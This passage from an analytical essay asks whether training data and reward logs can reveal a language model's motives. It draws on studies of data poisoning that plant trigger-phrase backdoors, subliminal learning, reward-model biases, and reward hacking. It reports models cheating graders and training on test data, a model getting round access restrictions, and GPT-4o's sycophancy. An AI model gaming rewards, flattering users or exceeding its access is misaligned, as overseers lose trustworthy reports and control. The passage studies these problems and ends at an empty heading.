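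One advantage of the EEA is that every condition in it affected the same outcome, reproduction. Training data can affect a model's error on new text, its distance from its final weights, or its answers to questions about power, and each outcome gives a different weighting of the data. To find the data that shaped a motive, a developer first needs a way to measure that motive. Tice and colleagues used a model's choices between two written actions as their measure. If a model can answer such questions well without having the corresponding motive, their method identifies the documents that taught it to answer well.

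## Training data too large to read

The argument from a complete record depends on people being able to read and understand that record. Nobody can read more than a tiny fraction of a current language model's training data. A collection of 100 billion tokens holds about 75 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 5 million hours to read it once, or 2,500 working years of 2,000 hours each.

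Most training sets are larger than that. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a typical range of 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's main pretraining stage used 5.9 trillion tokens, which Ettinger and colleagues drew from a pool of 9 trillion. Reading those 5.9 trillion would take one person about 147,500 working years. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, or 425,000 working years of reading. Some of that text is synthetic. DatologyAI, the company that prepared the data, generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the project, mostly by having software rephrase web pages. Even *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of pre-1918 Polish with only 3.1 billion words, would take one reader about a century.

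Post-training data are more manageable. The published post-training datasets for OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, contain about 1.6 billion tokens, so 40 people could read them in a year. This total excludes the answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning.

### Surveyability and epistemic opacity

Philosophers of mathematics met a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border match. Their proof split the problem into well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked because no person could do it by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can take it in and check it as a whole, and that this proof was not. He thought anyone who accepted it was relying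 partly on evidence that a machine had worked properly, as people do when they accept an experimental result. Most mathematicians have since accepted the theorem.

A training record is unsurveyable in Tymoczko's sense, because a developer can open any document in it but cannot take in the whole. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, used a related term for computation, calling a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that is relevant to what they are trying to find out. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a time limit, so that a process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey its steps in time to make it. On this version, a record that takes 147,500 years to read is opaque even if every page is easy to follow. Beisbart (2021),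 in *Opacity thought through*, grants that computer simulations involve too many computations to check but argues that this is only part of their opacity. The same is true of training data, since someone who had read every document might still not know how the data affected the model.

The identity from information theory shows what an unsurveyable record costs. Let S stand for whatever people have extracted from the history H, such as counts, samples and search results. Then

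U(M | S) = I(M; H | S) + U(M | H)

The first term on the right is the information about the motive M that the unread part of the record would still add. It is zero only if S contains everything in H that is relevant to M. Searching, sampling, AI reading and data attribution are different ways of producing S.

### Searching and counting

Software can search a training corpus without reading it through each time. Infini-gram, a search engine for such corpora, sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it, so looking up a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a compressed version of this index, described in *Infini-gram mini*. They indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one computer, and the index was 44 per cent of the size of the text. Counting how often a short phrase occurs takes under half a second.

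Xu and colleagues used the index to check whether questions from standard AI tests had leaked into web text. They cut each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called it "dirty" if at least 80 per cent of the strings appeared in the corpus. Of 24 tests, 12 had more than trivial contamination, and the contamination rate reached 40 per cent for SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. *Wieszcz-XIX*, whose developers audited their text before training on it, reports that outside audits of public corpora keep finding things the builders did not report.

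Another tool, OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), compares a model's answer with all the training data of an OLMo 2 model, 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. It finds the longest passages of the answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the most unusual ones and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length. An expert rated the relevance of an early version's top documents at 1.9 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

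Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. OLMoTrace also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did.

Search is therefore most useful to someone who knows what words to look for. A developer who worries that a model wants to avoid being switched off can count the documents that mention an AI resisting shutdown. The count would miss stories that describe this in other words, and nobody would search for a motive they had not thought of.

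### Sampling and rare documents

A developer who reads 10,000 randomly chosen documents can estimate what share of a corpus of any size is fiction, to within about one percentage point. But a random sample mostly contains common kinds of document, and rare ones can also change a model.

The clearest evidence comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each made up of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, even though the largest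 models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. If clean documents were as long on average as the poisoned ones, that corpus had about 155 million documents, and a random sample of 10,000 would have had a 1.6 per cent chance of including a poisoned one. For a 95 per cent chance, the sample would need about 1.9 million documents, which would take nearly 80 working years to read. Even then, the reader might not notice the poisoned page, because a page ending in nonsense is not unusual in text from the web.

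Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

A response to a trigger phrase is much narrower than a motive. The planted documents were also built to teach one association, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened it. The results therefore don't show that any 250 documents can give a model a goal. They do show that a document's influence need not be proportional to its share of the corpus, an assumption that makes a sample seem representative.

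### AI readers and data that look innocent

An AI system can read far more than a person. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, running a small model over 5.9 trillion tokens would cost $590,000. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training their larger reasoning model at about $2.75 million, so a developer could afford to have an AI system read all the data once. The system might still miss what matters, because some data affect a model trained on them in ways that can't be predicted from what the data mean.

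The standard case is the owl experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who call the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated it with other animals in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a "teacher" model to love the animal, discarded any output containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining lists. In one test on a Qwen model, the share of answers about a favourite animal that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent.

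Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose that learning to love owls changed the teacher's weights by d, and let the matrix J give the change in each output per change in each weight. When the student starts from the same weights and imitates the teacher's outputs, its first step is proportional to JᵀJd. The component of that step along d is proportional to |Jd|², which cannot be negative. So that step, on any data, including numbers, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or leaves them unchanged. This is not guaranteed if the two start from different weights.

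Later results show that shared weights help a student pick up its teacher's preference but are not required. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* measured the share of students whose preference became stronger than that of every student in a control group. In small Pythia models, the share was 97 per cent when teacher and student were copies of the same model, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two had different initial weights but were trained on the same text in the same order, it was 16 per cent, with a median gain of about 2 points. Chance would seldom produce more than about 4 per cent. The researchers had to retrain two models for this comparison because published models documented as having different initial weights turned out to share them, and relying on the documentation would have led to the wrong conclusion.

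Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters in ordinary training. Nief and colleagues saw it when they used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the opening instruction in the test differed from the one in training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports subliminal learning with all the weights trained, but in a model with only 160 million weights.

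Counting how often each number occurs can sometimes capture part of the signal. When the same researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only those frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the preference. In another family of models the figure was 5 to 36 per cent. A developer could notice that some numbers were unusually common, but could not tell from a table of frequencies that they conveyed a fondness for bears. Even knowing the teacher's trait may not be enough to predict the student's, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick up a related trait instead.

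*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects could be predicted before training. It used datasets that raise a model's preference for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom without mentioning them. A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both predicted no bias from any of the datasets. People and AI systems had already screened the datasets to remove anything that looked related, so this result counts less against the two methods.

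Their own method runs the untrained student over the data, averages the resulting internal values, and adds the average to the student's calculations while it answers test questions. It does not depend on interpreting the data. The table shows how often a Qwen model with 14 billion weights named each target.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
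| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method got the direction right for three of four targets but missed most of the effect for Reagan. The researchers tried several strengths for the added values and reported the best result, so hindsight may account for part of the agreement. The method still did better than reading the data, probably partly because it also used the student's weights. The same list of numbers changes one model a great deal and another hardly at all, so even a very intelligent reader could not predict their effect from the numbers alone.

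### Tracing an output back to its training data

Data attribution also uses the model, to estimate which training examples caused a given output. A good estimate predicts how the output would change if an example were removed and the model retrained from scratch. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this retraining the gold standard but notes that it is computationally infeasible, since each example needs its own training run.

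Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. The calculation starts with the gradient of the output, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in each weight. It then takes the gradient of the training example, which shows how that example pulls on the weights. A matrix called the Hessian, written H here with a hat to keep it apart from the history, describes how strongly the rest of the data hold the weights in place. Combining the three gives

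change in output if the example is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · Ĥ⁻¹∇ℓ

where n is the number of training examples, ∇f the gradient of the output and ∇ℓ the gradient of the example's error.

A model with one weight shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose it learns the average of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 by minimising half the squared error. Its weight settles at 10, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the example 30 is 10 − 30 = −20, so the formula predicts that removing it changes the weight by −20/5 = −4. The true average of the other four numbers is 5, a change of −5. The formula predicts too small a change because it treats the removal as a tiny adjustment. With a million examples, the error would be negligible when removing any one of them, but not when removing a large group.

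For neural networks, the formula is also flawed because it assumes that training has settled at a minimum and ignores the order of the training data. MAGIC, a 2025 method, instead works backwards through every update of the training run to calculate how the final model depends on each example. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes how a new model would behave on average if a developer retrained it on different data from how this particular model would have differed. The second question is harder, and it is the one that matters for the motives of a model already in use.

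Researchers measure the accuracy of attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 random subsets, each with half the training data, and a model retrained on each. The score is the rank correlation between the results the attribution method predicted for the subsets and the results of retraining. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

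*MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied MAGIC to language models on this test. Over a full training run of a model with 86 million weights, the numbers in the calculation overflowed. With those numbers capped, the score was 0.17 to 0.22, which the paper describes as near chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in a model with 152 million weights, the score was 0.86 to 0.99. A simpler method that compared gradients at a single checkpoint scored about zero. Attribution can thus be very accurate for a short stretch of training but almost uninformative for the full run. The models were also around a hundredth of the size of the largest Pythia model, so these results are weak evidence about the commercial systems that people worry about.

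*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reviews other conflicting results, in which ranking documents by shared keywords beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Recent studies cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers delete or reweight the data. *Under the Influence* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that a training example may score highly because it shares an incidental feature with the output instead of the feature of interest. If a model gives a deceptive answer as a numbered list, for example, the top documents might be other numbered lists.

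### Explaining a behaviour and predicting one

Most of these tools need a known behaviour to start from. If users notice that one of Souly and colleagues' models writes gibberish after a certain phrase, a developer can search the corpus for that phrase and find all 250 documents in seconds. Before anyone noticed, the developer would have had no reason to pick that phrase out from the many other rare ones in the corpus.

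Attribution has the same limit. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines a training example's influence relative to a chosen behaviour, which researchers have to express as a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. A developer could rank every document by its influence on resistance to shutdown, or on flattery, but each ranking covers only one behaviour, and the list of possible motives is endless. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is explanation, and that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next.

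Research on evolution has also often worked backwards from a known trait to its cause. Biologists knew about sickle-cell anaemia before they connected the gene to malaria, and nobody had predicted the gene from a list of ancestral diseases. AI developers have an advantage because they can search the training record once someone has found a trait. But this doesn't show that training data make an AI's motives predictable. Predicting a motive would mean inferring it from the corpus before anyone has seen it.

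### Whether a machine can do the surveying

One reply is that people do not need to read the whole record themselves. Mathematicians rely on a computer for the proof of the four-colour theorem. Humphreys defined opacity relative to a particular knower, so a record that is opaque to a person may not be opaque to a machine that can read all of it.

The comparison with mathematics supports the reply less than it seems to. In the four-colour proof, the computer applied a definite test to each case, and people understood why passing every test proved the theorem. No one has a test for whether a document contributes to a motive. In 2005 Georges Gonthier also completed a version of the proof that a program called a proof assistant checks from start to finish, and the part of that program that has to be correct is small enough for people to examine. People cannot check an AI reader in this way, because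 it is itself a network with billions of weights and a training record too large for people to read. Its users therefore have to assume that it reports its findings accurately.

They also have to assume that the documents contain the relevant facts. If a document's effect depends on the learner's weights, as with the number lists, the reader needs the model as well as the corpus. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the observer's limits. If so, a faster reader would not remove it. The reader's findings also have to reach people as a summary, and whoever designs it must decide what to leave out before anyone knows which documents mattered.

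Some automated methods can find a trait without a list of candidates. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) recover a subliminal trait from the changes in a student's weights. Their method relies on the trait affecting the student in the same way across many datasets from one teacher, while the effects of each task vary. They identified the animal preferences in Cloud and colleagues' experiments and suppressed them with almost no loss in performance on other tasks. But the method needs a teacher and a student with the same base model and several datasets from that teacher, and it works only after training has changed the student's weights.

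The most direct way to find out how a corpus affects a model is to train one on it and examine the result. For fine-tuning, this takes little enough time and compute to do before release. Wang, Xu and colleagues needed about 42 minutes on one processor to fine-tune their Qwen model on the panda data. A developer who does this no longer has to infer the trait from the record, but still has to think to ask the model about pandas.

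## What a recorded reward does and does not explain

A developer who stores every score knows how strongly reinforcement learning pushed the model towards each answer. In this narrow sense, the recorded reward is the pressure that training applied.

To infer a motive, the developer also needs to know which qualities of the answers earned the scores. Suppose a model gives two answers to a question about headaches, and one scores 0.8 and the other 0.3. The first may have scored higher because it was more accurate, longer, more confident or kinder, and we would expect a different disposition in each case. The log records the scores but not the reason they differ. It may also include a label such as "helpfulness", but that is only what the developer wanted the score to measure.

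### From a comparison to a number

Scores for open-ended answers are usually based on human judgments. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers write guidelines about qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and paid raters interpret them. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The developer then trains a reward model to give the chosen answer in each pair the higher score.

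Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out. It assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting reward gap for that pair is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. If 60 choose A, it is about 0.4.

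A reward gap of 1 could come from 100 people who would each pick A 73 per cent of the time, or from 73 people who would always pick A and 27 who would always pick B. Reinforcement learning favours A in both cases, but in the second it trains the model to give 27 people an answer they reject. The same survey warns that the procedure can behave like a "hidden social welfare function", meaning a rule about whose preferences count that nobody chose openly. A developer could tell the two cases apart by asking each rater several times and keeping every choice, but not from the scores alone.

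### Raters who disagree with one another and with themselves

In 2022 OpenAI reported that its raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. The same year, Anthropic found that its researchers agreed with its paid raters about 63 per cent of the time. Raters choosing at random between two answers would agree 50 per cent of the time. If each rater independently picks the more popular answer with probability q, two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so q is about 0.84 when they agree 73 per cent of the time and about 0.75 when they agree 63 per cent of the time.

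Some of this disagreement arises because people have no settled view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. When they had first called an answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 comparisons, which is not much better than chance. The experiment was small, and it concerned how an assistant should use what it remembers about a person, which may be harder to judge than whether a sum is right.

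Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that we should expect such results. Sixty years of survey research show that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, make up preferences on the spot, and interpret the same question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking them again would not reveal this difference, because each would give the same answer.

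Inconsistent raters can have a large effect on the data. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and the average rating moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They accept that raters are probably reliable when one answer is clearly better. The problem is mostly with contested questions about values, which matter most to a developer who wants to know a model's motives.

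### What reward models respond to

A reward model can also respond to features that the raters never intended to reward. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise right answer averaging 171 words, and a padded right answer averaging 477. If only correctness affected the scores, both right answers would beat the wrong one equally often. An older reward model scored the concise right answer above the wrong one about as often as chance, but did much better when the right answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, penalised padding.

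All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. Scores also depended on the order of the answers and on how closely an answer's style resembled that of a particular language model.

Fein and colleagues could correct some of these biases without retraining. For length, they averaged the reward model's internal values over long answers and over short ones, and took the difference as a direction, p. They then removed the part of each answer's internal values, h, that lay along it:

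corrected h = h − (p · h) p

This reduced the biases about length, expressed doubt and answer order. It worked much less well for style and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the truth. A developer can therefore know that a reward model favours flattery without being able to isolate what in the model produces it.

Sometimes a reward model can learn the wrong lesson from the comparisons. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a benchmark of human preferences for surface features that predict which answer people preferred. Among questions about safety, answers with apologetic refusal wording had 161 times the odds of being preferred. Raters may have been right to prefer refusals when requests were dangerous. But a reward model that learned to recognise apologies would fit these comparisons about as well as one that learned to recognise danger.

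Developers usually build a reward model by further training a language model, and some of the reward model's preferences come from that language model rather than from the raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical comparisons with identical settings, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama versions gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of comparison data. To explain a reward model's scores fully, a developer would need the pretraining record of Llama or Gemma as well as the raters' choices, and neither Meta nor Google has published one.

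### Scores that a program computes

Other rewards come from a fixed rule rather than raters, such as whether code passes a set of tests. People can read such a rule, and it scores the same answer the same way every time. But it also gives the same score to every answer that satisfies it, including answers its writer did not think of. A model that has to make code pass a set of tests can repair the code, change the tests, or write a special case for each test input.

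*Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives two examples from evaluations. In one, the model had to make a training program run faster, and it moved the computation into a function that ran outside the part the grader timed. In the other, it had to build a forecasting model, and it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Both scores were computed correctly but did not measure what the evaluations were meant to test.

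According to *Section 4a* of the notes, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of a set of impossible coding problems, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, cheated on 45 per cent. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rates to 20 per cent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. These were tests, not training rewards, but training can use the same kinds of rule.

Developers can search the record for cheating, and they find most of the kinds they already know. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a test of the system that monitors its training. For about 90 per cent of a set of known tricks, the system detected the trick often enough to rate it a severe problem. The tricks it missed included completing only the part of a task that would affect the score, and stating a wrong answer so confidently that a model acting as grader accepted it. Both would look like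 ordinary successes in a log of rewards. The second exploits the same weakness that Fein and colleagues found.

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include the two words in a check of the model's verbal habits. Since the launch, use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases did not seem alarming, and the company did not yet look for the cause.

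The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that they were concentrated in answers to people who had selected "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. They therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did, since (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

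OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers recorded during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers containing either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But it found that the words increased during training by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. The company also describes a feedback loop in which one model's answers became fine-tuning data and strengthened the habit. It found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

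OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which never came with that personality but mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex never to talk about such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

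The comparison of scores held the task fixed, so it is good evidence that the reward favoured goblins. The evidence that the reward caused the whole habit is weaker, because OpenAI does not report how often goblins appear in a model trained without that reward, and fine-tuning data may explain much of the increase in GPT-5.5.

### Finding the signal and foreseeing the habit

Without stored answers and scores, OpenAI could have established that the Nerdy personality was associated with goblins, but not which of its many rewards was responsible. OpenAI had these records all along, but nobody had noticed the problem from them.

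One reason is that a small difference in scores can have a large effect on behaviour. In the approximation that Christian and colleagues use in their 2026 paper, reinforcement learning changes the odds of one answer against another as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

Here β is larger when the developer lets the model move further from its starting point. If β is 20 and answers that mention goblins score 0.1 higher than otherwise similar answers, their odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If 1 answer in 1,000 mentioned goblins before training, about 7 in 1,000 would afterward.

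Suppose also that the scores of individual answers typically vary by 1 point around their average. Someone reading the log would not notice a gap of 0.1. They would need about 800 answers with the word and 800 without to make the gap twice its standard error. A computer can make this comparison in moments once someone names the word. But if a developer ran it on 50,000 words without knowing which to suspect, more than 1,000 would appear to raise the score by chance alone. More data and a stricter threshold would remove the false alarms, but the remaining list would include many words that good answers need. Somebody would still have to decide which words were mistakes, and "goblin" would not be an obvious mistake in a playful personality.

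The record was even less informative about how far the habit would spread. The reward applied only to Nerdy answers, so a careful reader of the record might have expected goblins only in those answers. A list of rewards does not explain why training spreads a rewarded habit beyond the conditions that produced it.

A similar but more serious case arose during Anthropic's early internal use of Mythos Preview, which sometimes got round access restrictions to finish a task. Monitoring had shown somewhat similar behaviour in training, but Anthropic said it was unclear how this would carry over to real use. The company thinks the behaviour arose mainly by accidental generalisation, and it would not expect to see direct evidence of that in the training data.

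Motives are much harder to investigate than mentions of goblins, which OpenAI could measure by counting a word. No single word identifies a tendency to seek approval or avoid correction.

### The update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later explained in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

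An invented example shows how this could happen when every reward does what its label describes. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a frank one, and the feedback reward scores it 0.5 higher. If the developer multiplies the feedback reward by a weight w and adds it to the main reward, then

advantage of flattery = −0.2 + 0.5w

When w = 0.2, flattery scores 0.1 lower than the alternative, so training discourages it. When w = 0.6, flattery scores 0.1 higher, so training encourages it. The two rewards are the same in both cases, so someone who studied each separately would not see the change.

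Before such an update, the main reward's effect on flattery would also be hard to notice, because a model that rarely flatters would rarely be penalised for it. The stabilising selection that preserves the eyes of fish is hard to notice for the same reason, until a species moves into dark caves.

OpenAI could in principle have used its records of weights and scores to calculate the total advantage of flattery, but only after someone had sorted answers into flattering and frank ones. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The test results looked good, and the people who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. A thumbs-up records approval but not the reason for it, so the same click can mean that an answer was correct or that it was pleasant to read.

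### A model trained to please reward models

Flattery and goblins are separate habits, but a model could also learn a single motive behind many such habits, which is to produce whatever reward models score highly. In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to have this motive. They first trained it on documents describing invented biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited biases it had only read about, so it had learned something more general than a list of rewarded habits.

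Four teams who did not know about the motive then tried to discover it. Three succeeded, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had neither its weights nor its training data, failed.

The result is weak evidence about the value of the training record in particular, because there were only four teams and the same three received both the weights and the data. The test was also easier than a real case in one respect, because the training documents openly discussed the biases of reward models, which gave any team that found them a strong clue to the motive. If a model acquired the same motive in ordinary training, the record might contain only many high scores for answers with various odd features. Those scores would not show whether the model wanted high scores or had picked up each habit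 separately.

### Reward code that saw too much

A developer can also be wrong about what a reward depended on. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read this text to look for bad intentions, and they often avoid scoring it because a model might learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and some science and mathematics. The error had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

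The log contained the scores that training used, but it was wrong to believe that those scores depended only on the model's answers and actions. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the company could have found this out with little effort by having someone read 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward code. If 8 per cent of the inputs contained reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − 0.92^100, more than 99.9 per cent.

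The same check would have had at most about a 1 per cent chance of finding an earlier error, which exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01 per cent of episodes. Redwood points out that these episodes came near the end of training and may still have affected behaviour. It suggests a more thorough test, in which a developer changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes.

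### Judges in evolution

Nobody recorded the fitness of ancestral humans, but much of it can be explained without interpreting a judge's scores. If someone died from eating a poisonous plant, the cause was the plant's chemistry, which a biologist can study today. Selection also had no designer who could misdescribe its purpose. Biologists often understand how a hazard kills but have to guess how often people met it, while AI developers have the exact scores but have to work out what the judge was responding to.

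This contrast is weaker for pressures that came from other minds. When a woman chose one man over another, or a band expelled someone, a judge did affect reproduction, and the judge's reasons have left no trace. Buller's objection that fossils do not show what ancestral mates looked for concerns such judges. Many of the motives that evolutionary psychologists most want to explain, such as jealousy and the desire for status, depend on these judgments, for which biologists have neither the scores nor the reasons.

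### Questioning the judges again

An AI developer who has saved a reward model can use it to score any text, as often as they like, including text that never came up in training. In a 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for Llama models and 256,000 for Gemma models. The table describes two reward models from the same developer.

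| Reward model | Highest-scoring replies | Lowest-scoring replies |
|---|---|---|
| Built on Gemma, 2 billion weights | "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope" | Words for violence, slurs, words for minority groups |
| Built on Llama, 3 billion weights | "freedom", "life", "connection", "opportunity" | Fragments of computer code, words for minority groups |

Christian and colleagues think that words for minority groups get low scores because they often appear in the unsafe answers that raters rejected. A developer reading a log of ordinary conversations probably wouldn't notice these low scores, because the questions and replies that would reveal them are rare.

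The method can cover every possible reply only when replies are one token long. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion two-token replies and 2,000 trillion three-token replies. For longer text, researchers have to search selectively or look for general patterns. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposed reasons for one reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers and tested those reasons with altered answers. It identified six suspicious patterns, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language. Further training against such patterns made three reward models less prone to them, though results on a test of general judgement varied by model.

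*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model whose score comes from many separate features, and uses GPT-4o to describe each one. One feature responds to text about privacy, respect and responsible communication. These descriptions may be useful, but they are GPT-4o's summaries of what activates another model's features, and a person would have to test them before relying on them.

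Developers can do all this before training a model, so they may foresee problems, which the log would not let them do. If OpenAI had scored many altered answers with the Nerdy reward in advance, it might have found the preference for goblins. It would still have had to think of testing creatures or judge a long list of favoured words, and it would not have learned that the habit would spread. The developer also has to keep the reward model, which Christian and colleagues describe as a "disposable" part of the process.

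Raters are less reliable sources of evidence than reward models. A developer can ask them to write down their reasons, as the raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could in optional notes. But if they made up a preference on the spot, the reason they give may be made up too. If a developer asks them later, they give their current view, which in nearly a third of that study's repeated comparisons differed from their view three days earlier.

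## Why one record is compatible with several motives

Even if a developer could read every document in a training record and explain every score, they could infer the model's motive only by assuming that the record determines it. Two critics of evolutionary psychology have attacked the same assumption about humans.

### Known pressures, unknown mechanisms

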